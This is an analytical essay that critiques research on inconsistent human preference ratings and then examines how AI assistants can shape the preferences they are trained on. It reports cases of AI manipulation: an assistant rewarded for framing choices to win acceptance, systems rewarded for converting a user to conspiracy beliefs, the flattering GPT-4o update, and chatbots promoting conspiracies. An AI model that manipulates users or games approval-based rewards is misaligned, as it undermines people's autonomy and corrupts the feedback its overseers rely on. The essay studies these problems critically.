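Ghafouri and his co-authors found similar prompts by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, out of a maximum of 1, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if the same person's scores for two similar prompts were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs of scores were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 were, but those 673 come from only seven pairs of prompts.

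They chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences they observed. But if differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation, whether that is 15 points or 2. The size of the standard deviation is therefore a better measure of how unstable people's judgments are than the percentages.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report a median rate of 56.4% among PRISM annotators, which is hard to reconcile with 19.9%. The median seems to come from a different pool, since an appendix describes 43,933 PRISM pairs, not 683. Pairing answers to the same opening message could produce about that many, because four answers make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations could yield up to 48,066. If the pairs came from there, the typical annotator just gave clearly different scores to different answers more than half the time, which is a normal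 use of a rating scale.

The smaller pool has the same problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 70 had identical prompts but different answers.

In PluriHarms, people rated the prompts themselves, and prompts with similar embeddings can still differ in meaning. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite each original prompt at eleven levels of harm, and their final selection could include two versions of the same original. Two similar prompts may therefore differ in how harmful they are. Ghafouri and his co-authors judged one prompt worse than the other in four of the seven pairs. In one of these pairs, the milder prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Across the four pairs, annotators scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. So in at least 44% of the "inconsistencies" in PluriHarms, annotators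 were noticing a difference that the researchers had noticed too.

By a stricter count in the same paper, 78 of 673 cases (11.6%) were inconsistent. In 47 of them, scores for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. In the other 31, the milder prompt scored more than 15 points higher than the worse one.

The most extreme case is a pair of prompts about a nuclear reactor. In the first, the user asks how to override the boron controls and raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms. In the second, the user asks for a plan to maximise power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers treat these as the same request in different words, but one annotator scored the first 100 and the second 0. The average scores were 79.6 and 64.7, so she was not alone in finding the first worse, perhaps because maximising power sounds more like something an operator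 might legitimately want. That hardly justifies a score of 0, but she may not have known what boron does in a reactor, in which case the score would reflect a lack of information rather than her view of harm.

The scores for two questions about finding security weaknesses in an app are better evidence of instability. The average scores were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3), but 22% of annotators scored the two questions more than 30 points apart.

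### Sorting 44 exact repeats

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four categories.

| Category | What they take it to mean | Cases | Average gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view on the matter | 25 | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | She forms a view as she answers, and it depends on what comes to mind | 14 | 33.1 |
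| Measurement artifact | She misread the answer or misunderstood the task | 4 | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | She cares about the matter but has no firm view yet | 1 | 22.0 |

One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 when it followed "Hello". The researchers could not think of any preference to explain this, so they called it a non-attitude. Another annotator gave 87 and 54 to a cautious answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced or evasive. An answer that only repeated the question got 47 and 1, which suggests that the annotator did not read it the first time.

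The sorting depends heavily on what the conversation was about. Ghafouri and colleagues classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They regard this pattern as support for their categories, but it was almost bound to appear, because they sorted the cases partly by the type of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. The scores themselves hardly distinguish the two main categories, which have average gaps of 36.5 and 33.1.

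Judging answers by content alone also misclassifies the original non-attitudes. The political scientist Philip Converse described these in 1964, when he found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers to the same questions at another time. Such unstable answers about politics would normally count as constructed preferences under the rules used for PRISM. Someone might also really dislike a chirpy greeting. To distinguish a person with no view from one who is torn between two, researchers would have to let her say "I don't know" or ask what she was thinking.

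Some of the 44 may not be changes over time. One annotator gave the same reply to a thank-you message scores of 100 and 50. Few people open a conversation by thanking a chatbot, so she was probably rating two identical replies side by side, and may have lowered one score because she thought she had to pick a winner.

The 57% figure for non-attitudes also covers only the inconsistent repeats. The researchers left out repeats with similar scores, so the figure can't show how much of PRISM, let alone of training data in general, consists of non-attitudes.

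### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

In the paper's best-known result, removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so this result relies on a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme, the researchers divided the variance of her scores within the theme by the variance expected among the same number of her scores drawn at random. Annotators with higher ratios counted as less consistent. They scored prompts 13.2 points lower on average than the others, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −.65.

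A low ratio means that an annotator gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, which is desirable only if the prompts are similarly harmful. Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and serious prompts. By this measure, an annotator who gives 95 to everything that mentions children is more consistent than one who distinguishes a safety question from a request for help with abuse.

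Capping scores at the top of the scale adds to the problem. Suppose two annotators rate the same six prompts, three of which share a theme. They agree about how the prompts compare, but the stricter annotator adds 30 points to every score, up to the maximum of 100.

| Annotator | Scores within the theme | Other scores | Variance within the theme | Variance of all six | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
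| Lenient | 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50 | 400 | 800 | 0.50 |
| Strict | 80, 100, 100 | 40, 60, 80 | 133 | 547 | 0.24 |

The lenient annotator looks twice as inconsistent, although neither annotator has made a random error. Strictness may therefore make people look consistent, which would produce the correlation even if inconsistency had no effect on leniency.

Random error could also contribute. If an annotator means to give 95 but errs by 30 points in either direction equally often, she averages 82.5 because scores can't exceed 100. But the same error would raise an intended 5 to an average of 17.5, so noise pulls scores towards the middle from both ends. It would lower the overall average by 13 points only if it were severe and most prompts deserved high scores, and most prompts in PluriHarms are borderline. The ceiling seems the more likely explanation. Researchers could test it by ranking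 each annotator's prompts before calculating the ratio, since ranks change little when someone is uniformly strict.

The 18.6% figure seems to add two results together. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict on whether a prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The sum, 28, is 18.7% of 150. Some verdicts on borderline prompts would also change if someone removed the lenient half of a panel for any other reason.

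### Two weeks of choosing between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, designed their study to include repeated questions. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They did this in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session with the facts and the patients' positions shuffled. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

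On average, people gave their less frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would give their less frequent answer about 38% of the time over ten repeats, so participants were far from choosing at random. But this measure makes people look more consistent than they are. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten gives their less frequent answer 20% of the time, but two of their answers drawn at random would disagree 36% of the time.

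Carelessness doesn't seem to fully explain why participants' answers changed. Careless people usually answer quickly, but answers were modestly less stable when participants took longer to decide. Answers were also less stable when the comparison was harder for them and when they took more facts into account.

It is less clear whether the changes were noise or people revising their views. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight that person gave each fact. People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired.

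Another 153 people were unstable in both their answers and their estimated weights. Their weights appeared to shift a good deal, but random answers would also produce apparent shifts, because 60 choices are not many for estimating eight weights. The measure of this shift also adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only grow. For three of the four sessions used for training, models trained on that session predicted this group's later answers less and less well. This is better evidence of real change, because constant noise would have made the predictions equally poor throughout, although growing fatigue could also have caused the decline.

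The order of a person's answers would help researchers interpret them. Someone who answers AAAABBBBBB over ten repeats of a question and someone who answers ABBABBABAB both choose A 40% of the time, but the first seems to have changed her mind and the second seems undecided or inattentive. Differing answers are also more likely to be noise if they come from the same session than if they come a week apart. Even so, Keswani and colleagues are right that choices alone can't show why someone changed her answer, so researchers need to ask for her reasons.

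### Excluding, weighting, modelling and asking again

Most of these annotators were judging on behalf of other people. Bob has the authority to refuse a feeding tube because it is his body, but nobody has that authority over which stranger gets a kidney. An annotator's judgment may matter as evidence of what is harmful or fair, or because she has a citizen's claim to an equal say. In PRISM, people rated answers to their own questions, so their judgments are closer to personal choices like Bob's.

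Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding non-attitudes and annotators who fall below some level of consistency. The evidential account supports dropping a score that carries no information, such as the 47 for an answer that only repeated the question. Dropping the annotator is harder to justify, because it also discards her steady judgments. In the kidney study, a consistency cutoff could remove the 153 people who changed most, who also tended to weigh the most facts, and leave the decision to people with simpler rules. In PluriHarms, it would remove many of the more lenient annotators but leave the panel's mix of ages, incomes and political views much the same, since none of these predicted the ratio well. Bernheim and Rangel's approach does not support this kind of filter, because their approach would leave unranked only the options a person switched between.

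Filtering can also misclassify individual annotators. The paper recommends at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. If engineers use 20 items and keep only annotators who repeat at least 15 of their answers, someone who repeats her answers 80% of the time in the long run still has about a 20% chance of being excluded.

Down-weighting keeps everyone in the data but gives consistent annotators more influence. If six lenient annotators with a weight of 0.5 call a prompt harmless, and four strict ones with a weight of 0.9 call it harmful, the strict ones win by 3.6 to 3.0. On the evidential account, this is defensible if consistent people judge better, but they may not, because someone can apply an odd understanding of "harmful" with perfect consistency, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. If the panel is meant to give citizens an equal say, it shouldn't use these weights.

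Engineers could instead model the variation. If people choose answer A over B 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a score 1.1 higher than B's. If half of the annotators had no view and chose at random, A would win 62.5% of the comparisons and lead by only 0.5. If the layout led that half to choose B every time, A would win only 37.5% and B would come out ahead. So answers from people with no view distort the scores most when something pushes them all the same way, and a model can correct for this only if the engineers have recorded what influenced them.

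Modelling can keep everyone's judgments, and it fits Thoma's view that a person who switches may be weighing her desires in a permissible way each time. It still requires deciding which changes count. Keswani and colleagues mention methods that give more weight to recent choices, which makes sense if people have revised their views but not if they are getting tired.

Asking the annotator again is arguably the most respectful option, because she decides which of her answers stands. It also gives better evidence, since she can say that she misread the answer, learned something or doesn't know. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 project, though a proper conversation about each conflict would cost more. The engineers would have to let her keep both answers, because otherwise her answers might be consistent only because they had required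 it. If she looks at her ratings of 87 and 54 and decides that the answer about Kanye West was evasive after all, she may be forming that view for the first time, partly because the engineers asked.

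## What an AI system should respect when it shapes what people want

An engineer who asks an annotator to reconsider an answer may occasionally help form her view, but an assistant that someone talks to every day can influence that person's views all the time. Its wording of the options can affect the user's answer, which the company may record as a preference and use to train the next version.

For example, suppose an assistant advises health officials on the disease problem and earns a reward whenever one of them accepts its recommendation. It chooses which programme to recommend and what wording to use. The officials respond to each wording as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, and the recommendation itself has no effect on them.

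| The assistant recommends | Officials who accept if it counts lives saved | Officials who accept if it counts deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The sure programme | 72% | 22% |
| The gamble | 28% | 78% |

Training will push the assistant towards describing the outcomes in terms of deaths and recommending the gamble, because that combination has the highest figure in the table, 78%. If the company then fits a reward model to the officials' choices, which they all made after reading about deaths, the model will score the gamble 1.27 higher. The choices will seem to confirm the assistant's advice, even though its wording produced them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because one wording sways people slightly more than the other.

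### Whose evaluation counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a mathematical form. Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function. They let the reward depend on *θ*, a person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. If *s* is the state of the world and *a* is what the system does, the probability of what comes next is

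*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Each action an AI system takes can change both the world and the standard by which a person judges it, so engineers have to decide which of the person's states of mind to use as the standard.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100. Once he believes them, he rates it at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0 and the system acts three times.

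| Whose evaluation counts | Total if the system shows him conspiracy theories | Total if it leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | +300 | 0 |

Carroll and his co-authors argue that systems which recommend videos or posts to maximise clicks come closest to using Bob's evaluation at each moment. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback comes closest to using his evaluation at the end, since people compare answers after reading them. Under either evaluation, a system would be rewarded for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

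Using Bob's initial evaluation avoids this, but if he already believes the theories, the system will keep him believing them and draw him back whenever he begins to doubt. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. This applies Bernheim and Rangel's demand for unanimity to states of mind instead of contexts, and it leaves as much undecided. Bob's preferences differ between his two states of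 mind, so the system may only leave him alone. But when someone asks an assistant about two treatments, it can't easily do nothing, because refusing to answer also affects what she does.

They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems welcome. Suppose the system plays Bob difficult music, which he dislikes until he learns to enjoy it. Most of us would mind this much less. Because the mathematics is the same in both cases, engineers have to supply the normative assumption themselves, as Armstrong and Mindermann found when they tried to infer goals from behaviour.

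### Approval a moment later

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

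The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment, and the ratings are only one of several possible causes.

The checks before release relied partly on the same sort of approval. The model's results on standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

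A flattering answer can put the user in a better mood before she rates it, so her rating partly measures the answer's effect on her. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its forum, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Longer-term feedback would help if people grew tired of the flattery. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which clickbait wins attention at first but loses users' trust, so only a system that looks further ahead learns to avoid it. But looking further ahead also gives a system more time to benefit from changing people. Converting Bob, for example, brings a net gain only from the third round.

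The episode shows that approval given straight after an answer can be poor evidence of what is good for the user, though it does not prove that flattery changed what anybody wanted. On the evidential account, this is a reason to give the buttons less weight but not to ignore them, since OpenAI still finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### How far chatbots move people

Influence of this kind matters less if chatbots can't change people's minds much in practice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered American voters, who spent the first four weeks getting used to it. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.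 Everyone else used an unmodified version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by about 1 point after the covert argument, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

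Lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. But among people who had at least one persuasive conversation because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Even so, users of the covert version found it somewhat more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasion seen in studies has not carried over to ordinary life.

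These findings are reassuring about a company that wants to slip political opinions into conversations about other things, but less so about a user who brings her own decision to an assistant. She raises the subject, stays on it and reads the whole reply. Her situation is therefore closer to the open conversation, except that she may not suspect any persuasion. Velez and colleagues also studied opinions about a public policy, which may not shift the way a preference about her own life would.

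She may not resist much either. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies saw an AI's position as fixed, which makes arguing with it seem pointless.

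Being persuaded is not always bad. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because they supplied more information more quickly. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Selective framing fits neither description well. If an assistant tells a patient the correct survival rate, a patient who understands it isn't deceived, but can't inspect the assistant's reason for quoting that figure instead of the death rate.

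Companies also can't rely on users to prefer the influence that serves them best. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The chatbots could raise or lower belief in the theory, and people rated a chatbot as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory than against it. Bob's case is therefore plausible. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. The same instruction would do little about framing, since the survival rate and the death rate are both accurate.

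### Standards for a role, or limits on influence

Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and their colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, because they change over time and with context. They propose that each AI system meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. They think learning a reward from people is still suitable for narrow tasks in which those people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale.

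Thomas's doctor, for example, owes him accurate figures and time to decide, whichever way he is leaning. Her duties can't all come from his preference about the operation, because he may not have a settled one. An assistant could have similar duties, which would guide its behaviour before the user had formed a preference. But people have had a long time to work out what a good doctor does, and the role of an assistant is new. People's views about that role could also depend on framing, so that someone might want a "frank" assistant but object to a "blunt" one.

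Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, stay closer to Carroll's mathematics. They separate what a system does, *a*, from how it presents things, *m*, and separate people's preferences, *θ*, from their beliefs, *b*. With *x* for the state of the world, the next step follows

*P*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁ | *x*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ).

This makes framing an explicit part of the problem. It also allows for two of the explanations of context effects, since a wording that informs someone changes *b*, while one that shifts the weight she gives to health or cost changes *θ*. The system tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole period, within five limits:

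- It should not create lasting conflict between her momentary wants, her goals, her commitments and her values.
- Looking back at the end, she should endorse what happened.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
- The less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

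The requirement that she endorse the result is too easy to meet. Thomas would endorse whichever decision his doctor's framing produced, and Bob would endorse his conversion. The limit on how far preferences may move is supposed to prevent such cases, but for framing it needs a baseline that nobody has. If the baseline describes a treatment by its survival rate, quoting the death rate counts as influence, and vice versa. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open and suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. For a medical decision, the natural comparison would be a conscientious doctor, so the baseline would again depend on the standards of a role.

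Someone who wants to keep preferences as the target can object that both proposals let other people decide how a user's preferences ought to develop. A company that trains its assistant to be "good" could easily favour standards that suit its business. And the most convincing reason to hold an assistant to any standard is often that its users would want it. People have preferences about how others influence them, and these may be steadier than their preferences between options. A patient who can't decide between two treatments may still be sure, in either frame, that she doesn't want an assistant to hide half the figures. We could therefore keep preferences as the target and include preferences about influence. Sugden relies on a similar stability when he says that people whose tastes vary still want the opportunity to act on them.

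This seems right about where a standard gets its authority, but it is less helpful for a user who has never thought about framing, or who has come to enjoy being flattered. An assistant also has to choose how to describe the treatments before it has learned anything about her. So even an engineer who aims at preferences needs a default way of presenting options, and can't derive that default from the answers it will produce.

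### What the developers have written

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the revision by saying that more capable models have to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Under the Spec, supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected.

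A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what someone prefers. Memory could easily restart the loop. For example, if an assistant quotes a survival rate rather than a mortality rate, the user chooses surgery and the assistant stores "prefers surgery", it will treat the effect of the wording as a fact about her in later conversations. Storing the wording along with her answer would at least let the model recognise that the answer is weak evidence of what she prefers.

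These documents describe the companies' aims. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. It is difficult, for example, when a user's intentions depend on how the model words its reply, because the model can't simply follow an intention that its reply will help to create.

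Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in the version of January 2026, also treats instructions as a guide to what people want, not as commands to follow literally. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and give weight to their long-term wellbeing. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. However, what someone endorses on reflection can depend on where their reflection starts. Both companies' documents combine respect for people's decisions with concern for their welfare, though OpenAI starts from what the person intends, while Anthropic lists wellbeing among the requirements of being helpful. Neither company makes momentary approval the goal.

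### Two treatments

Suppose Ruth has cancer and asks an assistant to help her choose between surgery and radiotherapy. On Monday, the assistant describes the results for 100 patients in terms of how many survived. On Thursday, it describes the same results in terms of how many died. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Monday's wording | Thursday's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 survive the operation and 40 are alive after five years | 10 die from the operation and 60 are dead after five years |
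| Radiotherapy | 100 survive the treatment and 30 are alive after five years | Nobody dies from the treatment and 70 are dead after five years |
| Ruth prefers | Surgery | Radiotherapy |

If the assistant is supposed to satisfy her purified preferences, it should look for an error to correct. She may have thought on Thursday that the 60 deaths came on top of the 10 from the operation. The total would then be 70, the same as for radiotherapy, and surgery would have nothing to offset its early risk. The assistant can ask her how many patients die in all, explain the figures if she has added them up wrongly, and go by the answer she then gives. If she understood the figures both times, there is no error to correct, and the assistant could call one of her answers biased only by assuming that the other wording was neutral.

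An assistant that respects only unambiguous choices would compare her answers across the two days. If she rejected going without treatment on both days, it can rank surgery and radiotherapy above no treatment. It should not say which of those two is better, because her choices between them conflict. But it still has to mention one first and describe both somehow, and this account gives it no guidance on how to do either.

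Someone who treats preferences as evidence would want the assistant to find out more. Out of every 100 patients, surgery kills ten at the start whom radiotherapy would have spared, but leaves ten more alive after five years. Which treatment is better for Ruth therefore depends a good deal on how she weighs the next few weeks against the more distant future. If her daughter is getting married next month, that counts in favour of radiotherapy. The assistant could also consider how former patients describe their lives, allowing for the chance that people come to approve of whichever treatment they had. It could then say which treatment seems better for her. But if it concluded that surgery was better, the evidential account alone would not rule out quoting only Monday's figures to get her to agree.

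Her right to decide does rule that out. On this account, the assistant should give her both sets of figures, offer an opinion openly if she wants one, and leave the decision to her. She may still ask for a recommendation or let her doctor choose. Once she has decided with a good understanding of the treatments, her decision stands.

According to Sugden, the assistant would help her most by widening her options. It might find a hospital with fewer deaths from the operation, find a trial of a new drug, or ask her doctor whether having radiotherapy now would leave surgery available later. His criterion doesn't require the assistant to show her both wordings. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev provide the reason for doing that, and they would also have the assistant tell her that such wording tends to change people's answers.

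The accounts also differ over what the company may learn from the conversation.

| What the company respects | What it could record about Ruth |
|---|---|
| Purified preferences | Her answer after she corrected a misreading, if there was one |
| Unambiguous choices | That she prefers either treatment to none |
| Preferences as evidence | Both answers, the wording that preceded each, and how the treatment turned out |
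| Her right to decide | Her decision in this case, without assuming that she would decide the same way again |
| Her opportunities | Which options were open to her, whatever she chose |

An assistant could follow much of this advice at once by checking that Ruth understands the figures, showing her both wordings and looking for other treatments. The accounts conflict if it has good evidence that surgery is better for her and she is still undecided. An assistant guided only by her welfare might use the wording that makes her more likely to choose surgery, while one that respected her authority would give its opinion and keep the wording balanced.

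Even with balanced wording, the assistant has to put one set of figures first. It could choose the order at random, but the company would also have to keep training on users' ratings from favouring one order. Otherwise, if patients gave slightly more thumbs-up when they read the survival figures first, the assistant would gradually learn to put those figures first.
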